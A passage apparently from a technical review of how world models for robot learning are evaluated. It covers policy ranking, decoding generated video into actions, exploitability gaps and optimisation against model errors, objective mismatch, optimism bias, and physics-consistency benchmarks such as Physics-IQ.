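| Lift over a robot that tosses a coin to choose its push | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Model B does better on every row, but its lift over the gentle robot is zero because that robot was already making the best choice. So lift depends on the baseline as well as the model. Ranking accuracy also depends on which policies are in the set. Almost any model can tell a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 5% of the time, so a high score on such a set is little help to a developer choosing between policies with success rates of 70% and 75%.

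*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats correct rankings and accurate values as more informative than accurate pixels. Correct rankings are enough to pick the best policy, but deciding whether that policy is safe enough to release requires accurate values.

### Turning generated video into movement

Some video models take an image and a task instruction and generate a video of a robot doing the task. The video contains no motor commands, so testers add an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action that leads from one frame to another. The robot carries out the inferred actions, and the testers check whether it completes the task.

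*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on nine real-robot tasks, using a decoder trained only on real recordings to turn the models' videos into robot actions. Most models succeeded about 0% of the time, while WoW reached 40.74%. Several of the same researchers had built WoW, and the tasks came from the team's own data, so its lead may partly reflect familiarity with the setting.

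A score near zero is also hard to interpret, because the video may be wrong or the decoder may be unable to read it. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, ran a control experiment that separates these explanations. They trained a decoder on 9,637 hours of data, froze it, and applied it to tasks it had never seen:

| What the robot carried out on LIBERO | Success rate |
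|---|---|
| The recorded actions themselves | 72.3% |
| Actions decoded from recorded video | 57.0% |
| Actions decoded from video generated by Cosmos | 0.4% |
| Actions decoded from video generated by Wan2.2 | 0.3% |

The decoder lowers task success by about 15 percentage points even when the video is real. Replacing real video with generated video eliminates nearly all the remaining success, so most of the failure comes from the world models.

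Raters who didn't know where the videos came from judged 77% of a sample generated by Cosmos to be plausible and thought 67.5% showed the task completed, but only 0.5% worked when the robot carried out the actions decoded from them. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took short recorded clips and moved the gripper by four pixels relative to the object. Success fell from 75.5% to 23.0%, yet raters still found 86% of the clips plausible. An edit of the same size in the background barely changed the success rate.

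Zhao and colleagues then retrained both world models with an extra penalty. During training, the frozen decoder inferred actions from the generated video, and the penalty grew when these differed from the true actions or from those decoded from the recorded video. Success on LIBERO rose to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos. The decoder did not change, so the gain came from the retrained world models.

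A model trained this way could learn to produce patterns that only this decoder reads correctly. To check, Zhao and colleagues gave Wan2.2's videos to two other decoders, using LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with changes to conditions such as lighting, layout and camera. The penalty had raised success from 0.5% to 29.9% with the original decoder. It raised success from 1.8% to 26.8% with one of the other decoders and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the other, so the improvement does not depend on the decoder used in training.

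### Training on generated data

Testers can also train a policy on episodes that the world model generates, and use the policy's success rate as the model's score. The first version of the benchmark WorldArena, from February 2026, combined this procedure with planning, policy evaluation and 16 measures of video quality. *WorldArena 2.0* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to touch sensing, to policies that learn by trial and error inside the world model, and to two tasks on a real two-armed robot, wiping a table and pouring water.

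The table shows the success rates, in percent, for six models on LIBERO and on the real robot. "Data" means that a policy learned from the model's output, and "planning" means that the model chose the actions.

| Model | LIBERO, data | LIBERO, planning | Real robot, data (two tasks) | Real robot, planning (two tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesserAct | 34 | 38 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 30 |
| Vidar | 22 | 14 | 40 and 0 | 30 and 10 |
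| Wan 2.2 | 10 | 24 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| Genie Envisioner | 2 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 20 |
| CogVideoX | 0 | 2 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 50 |
| GigaWorld | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

No model's output was as good for training as real demonstrations. Shang and colleagues also found that success rates on the two simulators correlated much more with each other than with success on the real robot. For example, TesserAct had the highest score in both LIBERO columns but produced no useful training data for the real tasks, while CogVideoX almost always failed on LIBERO but had the highest planning score on a real task. Every real-robot figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per task, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

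### How well video scores predict success

Testers could skip most of this work if video scores predicted task success. Zhang and colleagues compared two predictors across their models. The first, visual quality, was the average of two automatic scores for how attractive and how sharp the images look. The second, controllability, was how closely the predicted view matched what the agent saw after acting. Models with higher controllability had higher success rates in object recognition, but good-looking video did not guarantee success. Extra training on recorded actions and their results improved both controllability and success. For instance, it raised the success rate with the video model Wan2.1 from 58.3% to 62.6%.

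The "controllability" score is one minus LPIPS, a standard estimate of how different two images look to a person. It therefore measures how accurately a model predicts video given an action, which is less than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that LPIPS predicted success poorly on robot-arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Checking whether the gripper and object were in the right places gave a correlation of 0.55.

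The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In object recognition, an action mostly moves the camera, which changes the whole image, so comparing whole images catches the errors that matter. When a robot arm grasps something, success depends on a few pixels around the gripper, which hardly affect a whole-image score. Zhang and colleagues also compared whole models, while Zhao and colleagues took on the harder task of comparing individual predictions within a task.

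WorldArena 2.0's touch experiments show that the link between accurate prediction and task success can vary greatly between tasks. Of three world models that predicted both video and touch, Wan2.2 predicted touch most accurately, and it plugged in an HDMI cable on every attempt. All three failed every time at lifting a bottle, although a policy without a world model succeeded 80% of the time. Shang and colleagues attribute the failures to the length of the task and the constant adjustment of force it requires. Accurate prediction seems to have helped with the cable, but it did not indicate whether a model could lift the bottle.

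### One score for a whole pipeline

Acting well also takes exploration, a good reward and effective search, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out. Several of the experiments above changed one of these other components and left the world model alone:

| What changed | World model and task | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner compared about 11 predicted futures per episode instead of 3 | Stable Video Diffusion, object recognition | 53.4% → 61.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
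| The reward came from a vision-language model instead of a small trained network | Cosmos-Predict 2.5, ringing a bell | 67.4% → 54.1% | Shang and colleagues |
| A different decoder turned the video into actions | Wan2.2 with the extra penalty, hard RoboTwin tasks | 40.4% → 66.7% | Zhao and colleagues |

These effects are as large as many differences between world models. Changing the reward erased Cosmos-Predict 2.5's lead over OpenSora on the bell-ringing task. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 led by 11 points when policies learned with the small reward network, but trailed by one point when they learned with the vision-language reward.

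The two decoders were not compared on equal terms, since the better one had trained on the test tasks and the other had not. But this is common in practice, and a reader who saw only the two success rates might conclude that they came from different world models. A bad decoder can also make a good world model look useless. Zhao and colleagues built one decoder that described movements in the robot's own 3D coordinates and another that described them as seen by the camera. On unseen tasks, the first succeeded 0.0% of the time and the second 29.2%.

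The base policy affects the lift in the same way. Zhang and colleagues added the same video model to two different policies for the robot arm. One went from 44.5% to 46.5% and the other from 24.0% to 44.7%, so a developer could report a lift of 2 points or 20.7 points for the same model. The larger lift mostly reflects a weak starting point, since the weaker policy only reached the level the stronger one had without the model.

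Some robots act without using a predicted future. A world action model is a robot policy that learns to predict both future video and actions. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) noted in *Fast-WAM* that nobody had established whether such a policy needs to imagine the future when it acts, and their own system acts without doing so. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it succeeded on 97.6% of attempts at LIBERO tasks that it had trained on, but that score is no evidence that its predictions are accurate. Its success rate was 11.2% when the test tasks were missing from its training data, so the score also depends on the choice of training tasks.

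### Freezing the policy

Reka designed *WorldModelGym* to remove most of these ingredients by using a fixed policy that learned its task in the real environment. The policy first plays with real observations and earns an average return $R_1$. It then plays again seeing only the model's frames. The real environment and the model both carry out each action, but only the real environment supplies the reward, and the average real return from this run is $R_2$. The score is return retention, $R_2 / R_1$, the share of its normal return that the policy keeps. If the model puts an object in the wrong place, the policy will act on the wrong position and the real return will usually fall.

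This procedure needs no planner, reward model or action decoder, and it tests every world model with the same policy. The policy was fully trained before being used with the world model, so it can't have adapted to the model's errors, as a policy trained inside the model can. The procedure also requires much less computation than a planning test because it makes only one prediction per step. The benchmark covers 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks.

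Return retention tests a model only in the situations that one policy reaches, which is its most serious remaining gap. If that policy always pushes the cup gently, for instance, Model A could get a perfect score. The benchmark's main score also excludes the model's reward predictions, so a model that predicts no reward can get full marks even though no one could use it to tell which of two policies is better.

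The score also depends on the frozen policy. A policy that relies on fine detail may fail on slightly blurry frames even if every object is in the right place, while one that needs only coarse information about the scene may do well with a poor model. Latent models have to decode their predictions into images for the policy, so a weak decoder can lower the score even when the predictions are sound. Periodic real observations can also hide drift. If the model receives one every 20 steps, the score won't show that it would have drifted badly by step 50 without them.

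Even the ratio can mislead when returns are negative. In Acrobot, an agent typically loses a point for every step it takes to finish. If a policy normally scores −80 but scores −160 when it sees only the model, the raw ratio is 2, which looks like an improvement. The benchmark therefore has to convert returns to a fixed scale for each task before comparing them.

### The engineer's reply

A customer choosing between two complete robots may care only which one does the job more often, not whether the world model, the planner or the decoder is responsible. Yu and colleagues find the end-to-end success rate compelling for judging which system performs better with everything else fixed, but they want separate measurements when a paper makes a claim about the world model itself.

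The reply is right for that decision if the test resembles the job and includes enough attempts. If two robots get ten attempts each, one that truly succeeds 60% of the time will tie with or lose to one that succeeds 50% of the time in about two comparisons out of five. With 50 attempts each, this still happens nearly one time in five.

The success rate alone is not enough when an engineer wants to improve the robot or replace a part. Zhao and colleagues could not have known from a success rate of 0.4% whether to work on the decoder or on the video. They found out by running real video through the same decoder, then correcting one region of the generated video at a time. Correcting the background raised success from 1.5% to 3.0%, while correcting the area where the gripper meets the object raised it to 32.0%.

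## What happens when a policy is optimised inside the model

Fixed policies test a world model only on behaviour chosen beforehand. During planning or training, however, an optimiser (the program that searches for better actions or policies) keeps whatever the model scores highly. A high score can mean that the policy is good or that the model is wrong in the policy's favour, and the optimiser cannot distinguish between the two.

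A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return will tend to overestimate that plan's return, even when the model's errors have no bias, and the overestimate grows as it compares more plans. Suppose every candidate plan has a true return of 0.50, and the model's predictions scatter independently around this figure with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction among ten plans will be about 0.65 on average. With 10,000 plans, roughly the number of queries some planners make before each movement, that average rises to about 0.89, but the chosen plan's true return is still 0.50.

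Real errors also cluster where training data are thin. A model's training loss is an average over its data, so a region that the data-collecting policy almost never entered barely affects it. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a model can therefore have a low loss and still mislead a new policy that enters such a region. Hansen and Wang trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), and found that its errors were concentrated where data were sparse, especially at the edges of the data's coverage. Physically impossible events, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play after a point, were most frequent in these states.

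### The exploitability gap

Yu and colleagues measure the effect with the exploitability gap, which in symbols is

$$\text{XGap} = \hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi}),$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that an optimiser finds inside the model. Model A values the hard push at 1.08 and the gentle one at 0.90, so the robot pushes hard and gets 0.24. The gap is 0.84, and the robot loses 0.66 compared with always pushing gently. Model B recommends the gentle push and so costs the robot nothing, and its gap is −0.10 because it undervalues that push.

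The gap and the loss are different quantities. If $\pi^*$ is the best available policy, here the gentle push, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big] + \text{XGap} - \big[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the model undervalues the best policy, and the last is the advantage it predicts for the policy it recommends. For Model A, the sum is 0 + 0.84 − 0.18 = 0.66.

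The gap alone doesn't show whether a model will lead the robot to the right push. If a model overstated every return by 0.5, the gap would be 0.5, but the right push would still have the highest predicted return. If a model correctly valued the hard push at 0.24 but valued the gentle one at only 0.10, the gap would be zero, but the robot would use the hard push and again lose 0.66. The gap is therefore most useful when testers report it next to the policy lift.

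### Cheating in a learned Doom

The best-known early example of a policy exploiting its model's errors comes from the fireball game in Ha and Schmidhuber, based on the shooter Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model's version of the game from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

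Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of its predictions. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it over 100 rounds of the real game.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
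| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did no better in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. Choosing the controller with the highest score inside the model would have meant picking the worst of the five in the real game.

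The best controller was trained in a model whose temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had been raised above the level the model was trained with. The extra randomness made the learned game harder than the real one and its loopholes less reliable. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from, and the right amount could be found only by testing controllers in the real game. An engineer who can run only a few real trials can't tune the temperature this way.

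### Objective mismatch

It might seem that a more accurate model would solve the problem. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it need not. In the usual method, one program fits the model and another uses it to choose actions:

$$\text{fitting: } \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\quad \text{control: } \max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\right]$$

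Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The first formula maximises the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the next states that actually occurred. It doesn't include the reward, so better prediction needn't lead to better control. This separation between the training objective and the reward is called objective mismatch.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to yield higher reward when they measured accuracy on expert runs. This relationship did not hold when they measured accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states.

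They also altered the last layer of one good cart-pole model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller fail without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. The result shows that a check on likelihood wouldn't catch such a model, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the change was deliberate.

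Their proposed remedy gave more weight to training examples near the best known trajectory. It helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand, and models trained too close to that trajectory performed worse because they didn't handle small deviations. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed and classified the solutions proposed by then.

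*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examines three released families of world models on 26 Atari games and finds that errors in predicted return were concentrated at the few steps where a reward arrives or an episode ends. Pixel error at these steps was not unusual. A rollout of Pong can look right in almost every frame and still get the score wrong because the model missed one contact between ball and paddle.

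*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions. If two pushes succeed with probabilities 0.50 and 0.49, a model that puts the second at 0.51 will rank the worse push first, but choosing it lowers the probability of success by only 0.01. A single decision can be much worse than the best available only if the model has a large error on at least one of the options, so large errors in unfamiliar situations matter more than small errors everywhere.

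Objective mismatch does not always occur. *ε-WM* (2026) compares several models on a control task with joint failures, using the same planning method for each. The model with the lowest prediction error also had the highest average return, 93.1, which was 13.8 higher than that of MOLe, a rival model. This is only one task, but it suggests that prediction accuracy is a reasonable guide to control performance when the test data resemble the situations the planner will reach.

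### Imagined success

In recent robot models, many of these errors involve predicting success when the robot would fail, a tendency *MiraBench* (2026) calls optimism bias. In one of its cases, the video model Wan2.2 received a description of a robot failing to lift a milk carton and generated a convincing lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the underlying limitation is that such models sample futures that resemble their training data and don't solve for the physical outcome.

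In *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in policy evaluation. They write that world models can "self-correct" a policy's failures into successes, and that current designs struggle with the effects of actions even when the training data contain extra failures.

When a world model predicts success for an action that fails, a policy trained on its predictions learns to take that action. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives a clear example from a text game simulated by a language model. The policy tried dancing in a closet. The world model generated a response that dancing was impossible there, but still awarded ten points. The policy inferred from this one invented reward that amusing actions earn points, and it changed its next actions accordingly.

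Xu, Hu and colleagues measured the problem in released robot models and tried to repair it (*World Models Dream of Success*, 2026). They took successful demonstrations and altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it really failed, then retrained the models on both the failures and the sequences that still succeeded. The baseline received the same amount of extra training, but only on the original data. The table shows results on two LIBERO task collections. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success.

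| Tasks and model | Failing sequences predicted to succeed | Successful sequences predicted to fail | Chance that a successful sequence outscores a failing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, baseline | 79.6% | 31.0% | 50% |
| LIBERO-Goal, repaired | 30.2% | 38.0% | 74% |
| LIBERO-10, baseline | 2.5% | 99.1% | 48% |
| LIBERO-10, repaired | 2.5% | 99.4% | 49% |

Before the repair, the model couldn't distinguish success from failure on LIBERO-Goal at all. The repair helped a lot, but also caused more false alarms. Optimism is a poor measure by itself, as the LIBERO-10 rows show. The model hardly ever predicted success for a failing sequence there, but only because it predicted failure for nearly every sequence. The repair used altered sequences from LIBERO-Goal alone, and it did not improve the model's predictions on LIBERO-10.

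Xu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. In 30 predictions for failing actions, the baseline model showed success 27 times and the repaired model 10 times, according to an automatic comparison with recorded outcomes. In LIBERO, a model trained with 140 failures made by altering demonstrations separated good actions from bad far better than one trained with 140 new failures by the robot's own policy.

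It is less clear whether the repair improves decisions. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, one version of the repair made the model's scores more sensitive to altered actions but cut success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training raised this to 26 but removed much of the added sensitivity. Using a repaired model to choose the best of several candidate actions gave no statistically established benefit, and nobody has yet tested whether repaired models rank policies better.

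### When the model stays wrong and the return stays high

Optimising a policy can also hide a model's errors. If the agent keeps acting in the real environment and the model keeps learning from the results, overestimates of reward tend to be corrected, because the policy leads the agent to where the model predicts high reward and the new data show the actual reward. After a while the policy visits only states where the model is accurate, so the model's errors elsewhere go undetected.

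*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) shows the benefit of this process. It compares agents trained on recorded data with one that gathered its own data as it learned. All the agents learned their policies inside a world model. In the case the paper examines most closely, only the agent that gathered its own data solved the task. Its model's error stayed low throughout the test because the model had adapted to the agent's behaviour and the agent met nothing new. The low error is therefore little evidence of how accurate the model is in the rest of the environment.

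Underestimates aren't corrected this way. Suppose a third model gets the gentle push right but predicts that hard pushes never succeed. The robot pushes gently and earns 0.90, as predicted, so the exploitability gap is zero. Since the robot never pushes hard, its experience never contradicts the model. If the reward for a successful hard push later rises to 6, a hard push would earn 1.20, but the robot will keep pushing gently and earning 0.90.

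Fitting a model too closely to one policy's data is tolerable if only the original task matters, but it becomes a serious problem when the environment changes (*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, 2025). A high return is good evidence that the policy and model work well together, but weak evidence that the model can be reused with another policy or reward.

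### Remedies and their costs

One family of remedies makes the optimiser wary of predictions that the data don't support. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. A common choice for $u$ is the disagreement among an ensemble of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. In the cup example, these models would agree about gentle pushes and might disagree about hard ones. A penalty of more than 0.18 on the hard push would make the gentle one score higher under Model A.

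Running five models takes about five times the computation of running one, and the penalty also discourages good actions that nobody has tried. More seriously, the copies may all make the same mistake. If every copy predicts, as Model A does, that all pushes succeed equally often, the disagreement is zero and so is the penalty. *When World Models Lie* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery area and travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's members had all learned the old speed, so their predictions still agreed and the uncertainty score stayed below the alarm threshold.

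Hansen and Wang offer warning signs that take less computation and need only one model. For instance, they generate the same prediction from several random seeds and measure how much the results differ. Across about 9,000 held-out sequences, this and two other signals tracked the model's actual error. *MEND* (2026) also looks for suspicious parts of a prediction, and either moves them back towards valid states or saves the prediction for later training. Imagined success may get past a check of this kind, since a lifted milk carton is a valid state even if the lift wouldn't have happened in reality.

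A model with a reliable warning sign could abstain, meaning that it gives no prediction when its uncertainty is high. Yu and colleagues state what calibrated abstention requires:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\big|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le \epsilon \;\middle|\; u(\pi) \le \alpha\right) \approx 1 - \delta$$

Among policies whose uncertainty $u$ is below the cut-off $\alpha$, a known share $1-\delta$ should have predicted returns within $\epsilon$ of the truth. But a guarantee about typical policies can fail for an optimised one. If 95% of 1,000 low-uncertainty policies have accurate predictions, 50 do not, and an optimiser that picks the policy with the highest predicted return is especially likely to choose one of those 50. Testers therefore have to check calibration on policies the optimiser produces.

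Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts many of its rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task, particularly those where the current policy has failed, instead of at the beginning. It also uses a more stable video model and a round of retraining on data from the improved policy. Together, these changes raised the average LIBERO success of a policy trained on very few demonstrations from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, which uses its world model as a plain replacement for the environment, reached 50.9% with the same number of real episodes. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the starting policy, while WoVR raised success from 13.8% to 35.8%. On one real robot arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%.

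These results show that training inside an imperfect model can work well, although the headline figures don't separate the effects of the three changes. However, short rollouts can't show consequences that arrive after the rollout ends.

The retraining step in *WoVR* used 1,000 real episodes from the improved policy, on top of 1,500 from the original one. *Rollback* (2026) likewise keeps updating its model on recent real experience, so that the model stays accurate in the situations the policy is about to encounter. Both methods need real trials, which the world model was supposed to save, and the data may also become less varied as the policy improves. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two models on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 episodes from a policy, using an early, more varied version of the policy for one model and the final version for the other. The model trained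 on the early policy's data predicted held-out episodes better at every horizon on both tasks. The test favours varied training data because the held-out episodes came from many versions of the policy, but a model must handle such variety to be reusable.

The remaining approach is to search for the errors. *PROWL* (2026) trains an adversarial policy to find action sequences that the world model predicts badly, and trains the model on those sequences. Hansen and Wang use their warning signs similarly, and adapted their model to entirely new environments with as few as 50 real episodes. For testing, Yu and colleagues suggest searching for policies with the highest predicted return, running a safe subset for real, and reporting the exploitability gap and the failure rate. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* calls this kind of exploitation the most stringent test of a model's reliability.

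Adversarial search needs a real environment or a trusted simulator to show which predictions were wrong, and on real hardware the most informative actions may cause damage. *PROWL* keeps its adversary close to ordinary behaviour so that it doesn't waste effort on action sequences that no sensible policy would produce. Unless an engineer adds a similar restriction to an optimiser working inside the model, it may still find errors in action sequences the adversary never tried.

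## Whether predictions obey physical laws

The main advantage of testing a world model against physical laws is that they also apply to situations nobody has recorded. A log of gentle pushes can't show that Model A is wrong about hard pushes, but the laws of friction apply to both. Most physics tests also need no robot, policy or reward, so testers can run them on any video generator.

Testers score how well a predicted video obeys physical laws in one of three ways. They compare it with a recording or simulation of the same event, ask people or a vision-language model whether it looks right, or measure distances and times in it and check them against a physical law.

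### Comparing a prediction with a reference

Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, compares generated video with real footage. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes falling with a rubber duck in the way. Three cameras recorded each experiment twice, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a written description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

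Software then marks every pixel where something moves, in both the real and the generated video, and divides the overlap of the two areas by their union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

If a real cup and a generated cup each sweep across 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the union is 150 pixels and the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A second version of this measure compares the videos frame by frame, so motion at the wrong moment lowers the score. A third also accounts for the amount of motion at each location, and a fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. Two takes of the same experiment are never identical, so a model gets 100% if its video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

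VideoPoet had the highest physics score of the eight models, 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora had the lowest, 10.0%, although its videos looked the most real. A vision-language model asked to pick the generated video out of a pair was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and at least 74.8% of the time for every other model. Sora's physics score was low partly because it made camera cuts despite instructions not to. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule one out.

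*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the benchmark, corrected 57.6% of the test samples because the prompt was wrong or vague or the recording contained motion unrelated to the experiment. It also began scoring each video separately. These changes altered the ranking of six models, with Wan 2.2 falling from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. Better prompts alone raised Sora 2 from 12.7 to 25.3 under the original scoring method. Sora 2 had scored 42.8 with the old prompts in October 2025, so the commercial service seems to have changed, and a score for it may be valid only for the date of the test.

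One fault is harder to correct. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark treats the recording as the only right answer, so a model can lose marks for a different but equally possible outcome. Suppose a pencil balanced on its tip is equally likely to fall left or right, and both takes happen to show it falling left. The benchmark then treats the direction as repeatable, and a perfect model loses most of its marks on half of its attempts.

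Scores have risen since 2025, but scores on the original version can't be compared with those on the corrected one. The best score on the original version reached 62.6% by June 2026. On the corrected version, the Awomo-WM Team's *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) scored 45.5%, the highest of 17 models in a September 2026 comparison and 2.8 points above Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super. *MotionCore* (2026) reports 39.4% for MiniMax-H3, a newer generator, on a subset of the corrected version. On the corrected version, the best of these generators therefore still score less than half of what a second take of the experiment would.

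In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a simulation instead of film as the reference. They built nine scenes in the game engine Unity and sent the same sequence of actions to Unity and to an interactive world model. Unity records every object's position and speed, but software has to estimate these from the world model's video. They tested six world models, each in the scenes whose controls it supported, and found three gaps.

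A world model can follow a command and still get the physical consequences wrong. In a scene with a rolling mirrored ball, Google's Project Genie and the open model LingBot-World produced movement almost exactly in the commanded direction (alignment of 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect). But the motion that followed differed from the motion in the Unity game engine, with relative errors of 0.77 and 0.49. In another scene, a ball has to roll, strike and topple a beam, and set off a chain reaction. Project Genie kept the whole chain intact in 3 of 15 runs, although the vision-language model used as a judge gave the expected answer to 90% of questions about single stages. The judge passed only 13 of Unity's 15 runs, so a few of Genie's failures may be the judge's mistakes.

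Video can also look plausible while its physical quantities are wrong. In a billiards scene, Project Genie and Matrix-Game 2.0 left the ball within 0.83 and 0.45 metres of the right spot, but the errors in its momentum and energy averaged 26.8% and 23.3%. The corresponding figure for the Unity game engine is 4.9%, so measurement error explains only a small part of these errors.

Predictions can also be consistent locally but not globally. Waypoint-1.5 produced the smoothest and most stable shadows of the six models, but the shadows of different objects implied light sources about 98 degrees apart.

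A simulated reference can also be wrong. The liquid in WMEval's sealed-bottle scene follows a stylised formula, as Hu and colleagues point out, so a model that had learned how real water sloshes could lose marks for a correct prediction.

### Asking a judge

A judge can assess any video, whereas films and simulations cover only events that somebody has staged. The WorldModelBench benchmark (2025) tests whether generated videos follow instructions and obey physical laws. *RoboJudge* (2026) trains a vision-language model to score both, and uses it on 17 video generators. LingBot Video got the highest physics score, 3.96, but only 2.64 for following instructions, and came tenth overall. A robot arm that stays still breaks no physical laws, so a physics score is of little use without a score for doing the task.

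Models used as judges make systematic mistakes. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several of them could tell if the robot in each of 468 generated videos completed its task. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with human labels 74.4% of the time. Qwen3-VL accepted too many failures as successes, while the older Qwen2.5-VL rejected too many successes. Combining the judges did not cancel out these opposite biases.

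A judge might misread physics for at least two reasons. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models rely more on memorised knowledge than on the video they are shown. A judge like this might report that a ball fell normally because balls usually do. A judge comparing real and generated videos may also be detecting only which one is generated, so Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* pairs each video containing a violation with one of the same scene in which only the violation is missing.

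Model judges do much better on narrow questions. In *PhysQ2QBench*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol about specific conditions, such as which of two balls landed first. Its score exactly matched the reference for 95.3% of videos. Part of the improvement over Khose and colleagues' judges probably comes from using a newer model, but the questions are also easier, because each can be answered from one moment in the video without judging the whole.

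Human judgment isn't a reliable standard for robotics either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, most clips with a slightly shifted gripper looked plausible to raters but made the robot fail.

### Measuring the motion

Cui and colleagues avoid both judges and reference films in their numerical tests. A ball that falls from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so after twice the time it should have fallen four times as far. This ratio is the same in pixels as in metres, as long as the ball stays at the same distance from the camera. The score compares the measured ratio $\hat{R}$ with the ratio $R^*$ that the law requires:

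$$P = \exp\left(-\left|\log \frac{\hat{R}}{R^*}\right|\right)$$

This is just the smaller ratio divided by the larger one, so a measured ratio of 3 where the law requires 4 scores 0.75.

The benchmark applies the same idea to 23 tasks, including pendulums, shadows and connected vessels of water. Some tests follow one object over time, for example to check whether a pendulum keeps a steady rhythm. Others compare two objects in the same video, such as a long and a short pendulum. The two best of eight generators, MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5, averaged 0.76 on the single-object tests and 0.67 on the comparisons.

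These averages sound better than they are, because even a model that ignores the law can get a fair score:

| What the video shows | Ratio shown | Ratio required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped ball falls at constant speed | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Two pendulums swing in step, though one is twice as long | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

In the group of tasks that includes pendulums, MiniMax-H3 scored 0.95 on the single-object tests but 0.63 on the comparisons, below the 0.71 a model would get by ignoring the length of the pendulums in the table.

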